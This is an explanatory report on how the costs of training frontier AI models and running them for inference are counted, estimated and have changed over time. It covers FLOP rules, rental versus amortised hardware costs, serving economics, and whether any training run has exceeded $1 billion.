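# The cost of training frontier AI models and the price of using them: how both have moved, and why

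## How the costs of training and running a model are counted

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, pay for computing in two ways. Training a model costs a lump sum before anyone can use it. Running the finished model, called inference, costs a little each time somebody asks a question. The lump sum for the largest models of their day, called frontier models, has multiplied year after year. The cost of use has gone up or down depending on what is counted, and people who disagree about either cost are often counting different things.

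### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that the program multiplies with whatever it reads. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, pieces that are often part of a word, and providers bill by the token too. For each token the program works through layer after layer of multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with fractional parts is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second.)

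During training, the program predicts the next token in a text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run is the single long computation that produces a finished set of weights. Sources differ on whether it includes the RL stage.

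Two numbers fix the amount of arithmetic fairly well. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. In training, the program must also work backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward one, another 4N. Hence the two rules of thumb:

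training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the training rule at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts training compute the same way. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

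Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones (the "attention" step), which grows with the length of the text. By their formula, this work stays small as long as the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, where the omission hardly mattered. For a model with a width of 10,000, the omitted work equals the counted work at about 120,000 tokens, and people now give models texts of that length.

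A larger error comes from counting all of a model's parameters when only some are used for each token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the parameters are split into blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the rules need the active parameters, meaning those a given token passes through, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) sets out for training and Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) for inference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers published unusually full accounts, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate 18 times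 too large.

A comparison in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) supports this. Apertus-70B and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on nearly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, and on chips of the same generation. Apertus-70B is a "dense" model, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, and training it took about 6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters but uses only about half as many as Apertus-70B for each token, and training it took 2.8 million chip-hours.

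### From FLOP to dollars

To price a run from its FLOP count, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this equation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's rated speed that the run achieves. The share is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for ordinary training on Nvidia's H800 (a version of its H100 chip with slower memory and connections), and less for RL, because in RL the model spends much of its time producing text. They assume an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges, the equation gives a cost for DeepSeek-V3 of anywhere from about $4 million to about $18 million for the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

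DeepSeek puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this total excludes the earlier research and experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) recomputes the run from general formulas and arrives at 2.5 million chip-hours, about a tenth fewer, but only $2.9 million, because its assumptions work out to about $1.16 per chip-hour. Most of the gap in dollars comes from this lower assumed price.

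That leaves the question of which dollars to count. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked through the alternatives for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Buying the whole cluster (chips, servers and network) would have cost about $800 million. But OpenAI's run used up only a small part of the cluster's useful life, so for most purposes it makes more sense to charge the run with the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it, plus electricity. This is the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value from one year to the next, and compute

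amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. To take an invented price, a chip worth $30,000 with its share of server and network would cost $1.10 an hour before electricity. For GPT-4 the method gives $40 million.

Rental cost is simpler to calculate, since it is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the going rate at a cloud company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) used rental prices to estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Cottier and colleagues found that rental figures are on average about twice as high as amortised ones, and they consider the rental figures too high for developers who own their chips or have negotiated a private deal.

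Finally, development compute is all the computing that goes into creating models, including the final run, experiments, failed runs and the production of training data. For GPT-4, the amortised cost of hardware over the whole of development comes to $90 million. Researchers' salaries and shares are an additional cost, and made up 29 to 49% of the total for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely.

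| What one counts for GPT-4 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| All development, amortised hardware only | $90 million |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million |

The choice of method can change which of two models cost more to train. At rental prices, Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, well over twice as much as GPT-4. With hardware costs amortised, Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, less than GPT-4. Google designs its own chips, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost it about $5,000 each, so it does not pay rental prices.

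Such estimates can be checked against known costs in only a few cases. Meta's engineers noted in their logbook that the cluster for OPT-175B cost $2,500 an hour, and the run lasted 793.5 hours, so it cost just under $2 million. Cottier and colleagues' rental method gives $1.5 million, and their amortised method gives $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the final run's share of the project's budget comes to $1.2 million, which falls between the two estimates. Cottier and colleagues consider the amortised figures accurate to within a factor of three or four, a wide margin for judging whether a particular run crossed a round number. The two methods agree closely on how fast costs have grown, so either can be used to track the trend as long as the two aren't mixed.

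When the FLOP count is only a guess, analysts can estimate the training cost without it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster, the number of days it ran and the hourly rent for an H100 chip. Analysts often state the capacity of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work.

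Researchers disagree about how much more computing a model's whole development takes than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the multiple between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, based on models from 2020 to 2022. Denain and Wu divided companies' spending on final runs by their total spending on computing for research and development. The resulting shares were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its rival Z.ai, which imply multiples of roughly four to ten. Some of the difference may reflect change over time. Much of it comes from scope, since the company totals include basic research and unreleased models, and whether to count those towards the cost of released models is an accounting choice. Computing for the final run and for the whole development can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. Epoch AI judges that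 GPT-5 took less computing than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in its development as a whole.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages, and they strain different parts of the chip.

When a request arrives, the model processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill. Because all the tokens are already available, the chip can process them in parallel, using large multiplications that keep its arithmetic units busy. During prefill, the server also stores some intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again.

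Writing the answer (decode) works differently, because each new token depends on the one before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. For every token, the chip fetches the weights and the whole cache of the conversation so far from its memory. Manufacturers package the chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because ordinary memory is far too slow. Even with HBM, fetching the data takes much longer than doing the calculations.

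Erdil writes the time per step as the larger of two quantities:

time to read the weights = bytes of weights ÷ memory speed

time for the arithmetic = 2 × parameters × users served together ÷ arithmetic speed

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3 8B fill 16 gigabytes. By Erdil's figure, a single H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so it reads the weights in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 16 billion operations, takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. A chip serving one user has to read all the weights for each token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

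The remedy is batching, in which the server fetches the weights once and uses them to compute the next step of many users' requests. Each additional user adds almost no cost, because the step takes no longer until the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. On the numbers above, that happens at about 300 users. Beyond this point, a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without making tokens any cheaper.

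In practice the cache usually limits the batch size well before that. Each conversation needs its own cache, so the server cannot share it across the batch as it does the weights, and it grows with every token. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, calculate that a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes up 512 mebibytes (a little over half a gigabyte) in Llama 3.1 8B. On an Nvidia L4, a small chip with 24 gigabytes, at most 15 such prompts fit beside the weights. An H100 has 64 gigabytes left after the same weights, which is enough for 300 users only if each stays within about 1,600 tokens, a few pages of text. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one user takes 17.2 gigabytes, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, so the H100 has room for only three such users.

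Long conversations greatly reduce output because fewer of them fit in memory at once. An H100 with full memory can read all of it about 40 times a second, regardless of what it holds, and each pass produces one token per user. So 300 short conversations yield at most about 12,500 tokens a second, and three very long ones about 150. The three long conversations' caches and the weights take up 68 gigabytes, slightly less than the full memory, which makes those passes a little faster. A server also has to reserve memory for incoming prompts, so *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) models batch size as the cache memory that remains after those reservations.

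Designers have worked hard to shrink the cache for this reason. At 128,000 tokens, it would take 68.7 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B, four times as much as in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, where groups of attention units share what they store. DeepSeek's models compress the cache further.

A server can also save memory when many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, by keeping one copy of the cache for that part. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that the L4 could then hold 139 prompts instead of 15 if all the prompts had 90% of their text in common. That share is plausible. In measurements they cite of agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) and other uses with long prompts, 85 to 97% of prompt tokens also occur in another request. Reuse also reduces the amount of text the model has to process. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long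 conversation whose beginning is already in the cache may need less new work than a short prompt that the server has never processed.

Mixture-of-experts models need little arithmetic per token but a lot of memory, because any token might use any expert and so all of them must stay loaded. With one user, the chip reads only the experts that the user's token needs. With many users, different tokens need different experts, and the chip reads nearly all of them at each step. If one expert in sixteen is active per token, Erdil's formula gives 64% of the experts read for a batch of 16 users and 98% for a batch of 64. The arithmetic per user is still small, so it takes far more users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total as active parameters, so it needs about 18 times as many users as a dense model. A provider therefore needs many more simultaneous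 customers to reach the same economy of scale, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out, and a sparse model that is cheap for DeepSeek to run may be expensive for a hospital with forty users.

### What a million tokens costs to produce

A machine's cost per token is its hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Eight chips at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour. If together they produce 10,000 tokens a second, they produce 36 million in an hour, and a million tokens cost about $0.67. If the same chips at the same rent produce only 1,000 a second, a million tokens cost about $6.67. At $3 an hour, the single H100 above produces a million tokens for about $0.07 with 300 short conversations and for about $5.60 with three very long ones. Both H100 figures are theoretical minimums, and real servers cost more per token.

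LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports the cost of running DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s, in machines of eight, with separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each writing machine produced 22,300 tokens a second, which the team prices at $0.20 per million. That implies a rent of about $2 per chip-hour; at $3, the cost would be $0.30 per million. Each reading machine processed 52,300 tokens a second, so an input token cost less than half as much as an output token. A more conventional arrangement on the same hardware produced about a fifth as many output tokens. LMSYS attributes the gain largely to batches four times as large, which were possible because spreading the experts over more chips freed memory on each. The team measured each stage assuming that it never had to wait for the other,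 so the results are somewhat optimistic. DeepSeek's own service, on H800s and with live traffic, averaged 14,800 output tokens a second per machine.

Generating answers faster for each user raises the cost per token because fewer users can share a chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on H100s at $0.44 per million tokens when each user gets 45 tokens a second, and at $1.16 when each gets 71. The cost of running a model on a given chip can therefore be stated only for a particular speed, conversation length and number of customers.

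### What the user pays

All of these are serving costs, what the provider spends on computing to answer users. The list price is the published charge per million input or output tokens, which the provider can set at any level. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed figures for one day of its service, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces. Chips cost $87,072 at an assumed $2 an hour, and revenue would have been $562,027 if the company had billed every token at the list price of its R1 model. That hypothetical revenue is more than six times the chip cost, which excludes training and staff. Erdil found that companies competing to host Meta's openly available Llama 3 models in 2024 charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. A fall in the list price alone therefore does not show whether computing became cheaper or the provider's margin shrank.

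A model usually has more than one list price. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of a biology project that used AI agents heavily, gives the peak rates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro as $3.96 per million output tokens, $1.32 per million input tokens that are not in the server's cache, and $0.044 per million that are. All three rates are halved outside peak hours. Because uncached input costs thirty times as much as cached input, an agent that resends the same long history at every step can use an enormous number of tokens for a modest charge.

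For the cost of use, then, four measures are in circulation, and they answer different questions.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price on the market, at a given date, for a model that reaches a set score on a particular benchmark (a standard test). It shows how quickly an ability becomes cheap after it first appears. The newest model's list price is what a provider charges per token for its best current model, so the abilities being priced change over time. Cost per task is the price of all the tokens used to finish a piece of work, including failed attempts, so a model that succeeds half the time has a cost per task of twice its price per attempt. The total bill for a month or a year is the cost per task times the number of tasks, plus the cost of anything else the work uses. The biology project's bill was $7,703, more than half of which went to renting chips for its own experiments.

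These measures can diverge widely. In its first year, a hypothetical company pays $10 per million tokens for the best model available and uses 20,000 tokens on each of 1,000 tasks, so it spends 20 cents per task and $200 in total. A year later, a small model matches the old one at $1 per million tokens, so the fixed-capability price has fallen by 90%. The newest model still costs $10 per million, but the company chooses it because it solves harder problems. The new model reasons at length and uses 100,000 tokens per task, so each task costs $1. Because the results are good, the company uses it for 3,000 tasks and spends $3,000.

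## Whether a single training run has cost more than $1 billion

The highest dollar estimates for training a named model are about $500 million, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated FLOP count of any model. It may well have cost more than $1 billion at cloud rental prices, but that is an inference from the FLOP count. Costs are higher when counted in other ways. Buying the hardware for a run on the scale of GPT-4 already cost close to $1 billion in 2023, and OpenAI spent several billion dollars on development compute in 2024 alone.

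### The 2024 study and its forecast

The standard estimates go back to Cottier and colleagues. They started from a database of 796 notable models and kept the 41 that ranked among the ten with the most training compute at release. These 41 date from late 2015 to the end of 2023. To estimate training costs, they collected 142 historical prices for AI chips, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. Google doesn't sell its own AI chips (TPUs), so for Google's models they used a price between the estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

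In this sample, the amortised cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. An estimate based on rental prices gave a factor of 2.5. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raised the growth rate to a factor of about 3 a year. The costs of individual models also differ widely from the trend, which explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

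Most of the money goes on hardware. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the whole development cost of four models, including staff. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of that cost and energy 2 to 6%. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, as the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. It was highest, at 49%, for Google's Gemini Ultra, which lists 941 contributors and ran on cheap in-house chips. The study leaves out the cost of data centre buildings and of buying training data, so its totals are somewhat low.

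Its forecast is a simple extrapolation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at an amortised cost of $40 million, and 2.4-fold growth a year takes that to about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. But the date is uncertain. The most expensive run would reach $1 billion in late 2027 at the low end of the growth rate's confidence interval, and in spring 2026 at the high end.

### The trend since then

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page last updated in November 2026, gives faster growth. The compute used to train frontier language models has risen 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. These two figures fit together. A run's cost is the amount of arithmetic divided by the arithmetic that a dollar buys, and chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. So costs should grow by about

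5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

which is nearly the same as Epoch AI's own figure. The check is a rough one, since the two inputs cover different periods and the division assumes that developers keep their chips equally busy from year to year. It can also fail badly for any single year, because chip performance per dollar jumps with each new generation and barely moves in between.

The difference between 2.4 and 3.5 is not evidence that growth accelerated, because Cottier and colleagues' sample runs from 2016 to 2023 and includes non-language models. Excluding TPUs alone raises their figure from 2.4 to about 3.

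The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly than either trend. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts that record in 2023 dollars, using Epoch AI's amortised estimates. As of July 2026 it was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which means it had about doubled every year for three years and four months. If GPT-4's $40 million had grown 2.4 times a year, the record would have been about $740 million by then, and at 3.5 times a year it would have been $2.6 billion.

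Part of the shortfall is due to Cottier and colleagues' forecast starting too high. It extrapolates from GPT-4, which was the most expensive model of its day and so lies above a trend fitted to the ten largest models. Developers also found that they could gain more from reinforcement learning on a modest model than from a bigger model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

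Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database, counts 1,102 notable models and notes that about half have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest training cost derived from such a database is therefore a minimum, and some developer may have spent more without outsiders being able to tell.

### Pricing a large run

A run on 100,000 chips that lasts 120 days uses

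100,000 × 120 × 24 = 288 million chip-hours

A 120-day run on 100,000 chips costs $576 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour and about $1 billion at $3.50. Rents have varied by more than this between customers and years, so the same run could cost more or less than $1 billion. At $2, a developer would have to keep the 100,000 chips busy for almost seven months to spend $1 billion.

If the developer instead owns the chips, and each cost $30,000 including its share of server and network (an invented figure), the cluster cost $3 billion. At the rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume, the run uses up about $320 million of the cluster's value, and electricity adds perhaps $50 million. The same run therefore cost $370 million counting depreciation and electricity, $576 million at the rental price, or $3 billion counting the purchase of the whole cluster.

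Measured by the purchase cost of the equipment used, a single training run has cost more than $1 billion. GPT-4's cluster would have cost about $800 million to buy, and Cottier and colleagues found purchase costs growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $1 billion in about three months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so a developer who trains on a tenth of such a site is using nearly $4 billion worth of equipment and buildings.

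Rental and amortised costs are harder to settle, and the evidence differs from model to model.

OpenAI released **GPT-4.5** in early 2025. Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each H100 rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. These ranges span the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying their midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) gives about $390 million, close to the $400 million that Aigazine reports from Epoch AI's chart.

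Taking the top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, so the ranges don't rule out a billion-dollar run, but they make it unlikely. If the three quantities vary independently, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4.5 cost more than $1 billion is about 3%.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. It based this estimate on what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and scaled it up using xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. At rents of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost estimate is $490 million. A separate calculation from depreciation and electricity gives the same figure.

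Both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. If xAI used half as many, both estimates are twice as high as they should be. The agreement does suggest that the choice between rental and amortised cost matters less here than for older models, where Cottier and colleagues found a gap of about two to one. Grok 4 would have cost $1 billion only at a rent above $4 per chip-hour, or with twice the chip-hours.

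Our World in Data estimates that training **GPT-6 Astra** took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure in the database. It doesn't give a cost, but we can estimate one with Denain and Wu's equation. On H100s running at 35% of their rated speed, the training would take about 750 million chip-hours and cost $1.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu's full ranges for ordinary training (15 to 35% utilisation, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour) give $1.1 billion to $5.3 billion.

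Every value in that range is above $1 billion, but a model of late 2026 was probably not trained on H100s. According to Epoch AI, the amount of computation a dollar buys roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over the market. Halving the range to account for this gives about $600 million to $2.6 billion. Using 8-bit numbers for some of the arithmetic would lower the cost further, because chips process less precise numbers faster. The FLOP count is also an estimate. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the best candidate for the first billion-dollar run at rental prices, but it may have cost less than that. The case is weaker still on the amortised measure, which usually gives a lower figure.

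A leading model can cost far less than $1 billion to train. Willison (2025) passed on a message from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its top model in early 2025, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though future models would be much bigger. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, cited a newer statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. On H100s, with the same ranges for utilisation and rent, 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Another user pointed out in reply that the year's largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

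| Model | Release | Cost of the training run | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million amortised, $78 million rental | Chip-hours and historical prices |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | A few tens of millions | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | About $400 million rental | Cluster size, duration and rent |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million by either method | Chip-hours scaled up from Grok 3 |
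| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | At most $120–560 million rental | Anthropic's FLOP ceiling, priced on H100s |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Roughly $0.6–5 billion rental | Estimated FLOP, priced on H100 or Blackwell chips |

### Why the final run is a small part of the cost

Much of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 does not appear in such a table. Epoch AI reconstructed that spending from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing to train models and $1.8 billion on inference. It also booked $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a larger sum spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full amount for research computing $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion.

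The final training run for GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. The final runs for everything else OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost about $80 million in total, according to Aigazine. That leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release.

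These figures are unaudited. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research". The assumption that the company spreads research costs over two years has a modest effect on the result. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total under that assumption, 12% if the $1 billion was simply the year's research spending, and 7% if the accountants spread the cost over four years.

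A developer can spend ten times as much on preparation as on the run itself because it can't tell from theory which training recipe will work best at full scale. It tries many recipes on small models, tests the promising ones on larger models, and commits a whole cluster for months only at the end. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to be sure of the algorithm before making such a large commitment. Grok 4 may show what happens without enough of this preparation. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect it lacked improvements that the other companies had found by experiment.

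If this explanation is right, a company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many of the experiments, and its final runs should take a larger share of its budget. Denain and Wu checked this against roughly a year of spending at each of two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, both far less than OpenAI. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't fit. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

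These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

Whether developing a single model has cost more than $1 billion depends on how one divides the cost of shared research among models. Applying Cottier and colleagues' multiples to GPT-4.5's $400 million gives a range of $480 million to $1.6 billion. Spreading OpenAI's whole research budget over its final runs in proportion to their cost would assign about $4 billion to GPT-4.5. OpenAI as a whole spent well over $1 billion a year, and Epoch AI cites projections that its spending on research and development computing would rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

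### Where a run ends

Until about September 2024, including reinforcement learning in an estimate of a training run's cost made little difference. Most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token, as for all later training. Then developers learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, and additional reinforcement learning began to produce worthwhile gains.

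In Epoch AI's illustration, a model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of training after that. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining. This is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but not quickly, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary, because RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra's place at the top of the database confirms this.

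By mid-2025, an estimate of a training run's cost could change by a factor of two depending on whether it included reinforcement learning (RL). xAI used as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a technology news summary. If the chip-hours were also split evenly, counting only pretraining would put the run at about $245 million instead of $490 million.

Each FLOP costs more in RL than in pretraining, because chips run further below their rated speed. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in RL, though an appendix to the same article uses 1 to 10%. If half of GPT-6 Astra's arithmetic was RL at 10% of rated speed and the rest ran at 35%, its cost on H100s at $2 an hour would rise from $1.5 billion to $3.4 billion.

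A model's training cost also depends on whether it includes the pretrained model it was built from. Developers can train several reasoning models from one pretrained model, as OpenAI is presumed to have done with GPT-4o and the o-series. The cost of o3 could therefore mean the additional training alone, or it could include GPT-4o. Epoch AI put the additional compute for the whole o-series at 1 to 30% of the compute used for the underlying models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the database entry for a model covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. That is sensible for one model, but adding up the entries counts the shared pretraining more than once. Denain and Wu needed a company total, so they counted it once.

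Synthetic data raises the same problem. A developer can have a large model write training text for a smaller one. The small model's run is then cheap, partly because some of what the small model learned came from the large model's earlier, separately funded run. There is no standard convention for how much of that earlier run's cost to count toward the small model.

### Dario Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known predictions of billion-dollar training runs. He had better information than most, but he rarely specified which costs he meant.

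In April 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, The Decoder reported. That was accurate, at least at rental prices, which give $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. He added that the models then in training, due late that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion". The best test of this is GPT-4.5, which cost about $400 million. That is closer to $1 billion than to $100 million in ratio, but closer to $100 million in dollars. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released around the same time, was cheaper by a factor of ten or more.

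His predictions for later years were less accurate. In the same interview, he expected costs to approach $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In a longer interview late in 2024, which Marketing AI Institute summarised, he guessed that runs already cost around $1 billion, would cost a few billion in 2025, and might cost more than $10 billion in 2026. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he also described models that cost up to $10 billion as something "which now we're getting to". The highest estimate for a 2025 run is $490 million, for Grok 4, which is several times less than "a few billion" and about a twentieth of $10 billion. For 2026, even the most expensive assumptions put GPT-6 Astra's ordinary training at $5.3 billion, and the more likely ones put it well below that.

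The $10 billion figure fits company budgets much better than the cost of single runs. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 was close to $10 billion, and Anthropic spent nearly that much in the third quarter of 2026 on all its computing and infrastructure, including serving customers. Amodei may have meant something like a whole development programme, but he was talking about the cost of training a model, and most listeners would have understood a single run.

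On the podcast *In Good Company* in mid-2024, Entrepreneur reported, he raised his forecast to "$10 or $100 billion" in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". For a run to reach $100 billion by the end of 2027, costs would have to rise about 65-fold in the year that remains, from the $1.5 billion estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The trend is 3.5-fold a year. In late 2024 he made the more modest forecast that by 2027 companies would have ambitions to build $100 billion training clusters. That figure is the purchase price of a cluster, which for GPT-4 was twenty times the amortised cost of the run. At the same ratio, a run on a $100 billion cluster would cost about $5 billion.

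## Whether spending on training can keep multiplying

At the recent trend of 3.5-fold growth a year, a training run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost about $18 billion in 2028 and $64 billion in 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic justify buying far more computing each year by saying that customers want more than they can supply. Epoch AI argues that the two companies' growth must slow within a few years, because the money, power and chips available to the whole industry are growing more slowly. Other researchers think the sums matter less than they seem to, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. The companies' own plans fit Epoch AI's view best, since they have spending rising steeply until 2030 but growing much more slowly than it does now.

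### More computing, more revenue

Spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI's spending therefore grew an average of 2.3-fold a year over those nine years, slower than its recent threefold rate.

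An OpenAI spokesman said in late 2025 that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today" (Fortune, 2025). On this account, a better model attracts customers, whose payments justify buying more chips to serve them and train the next model. Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew even faster.

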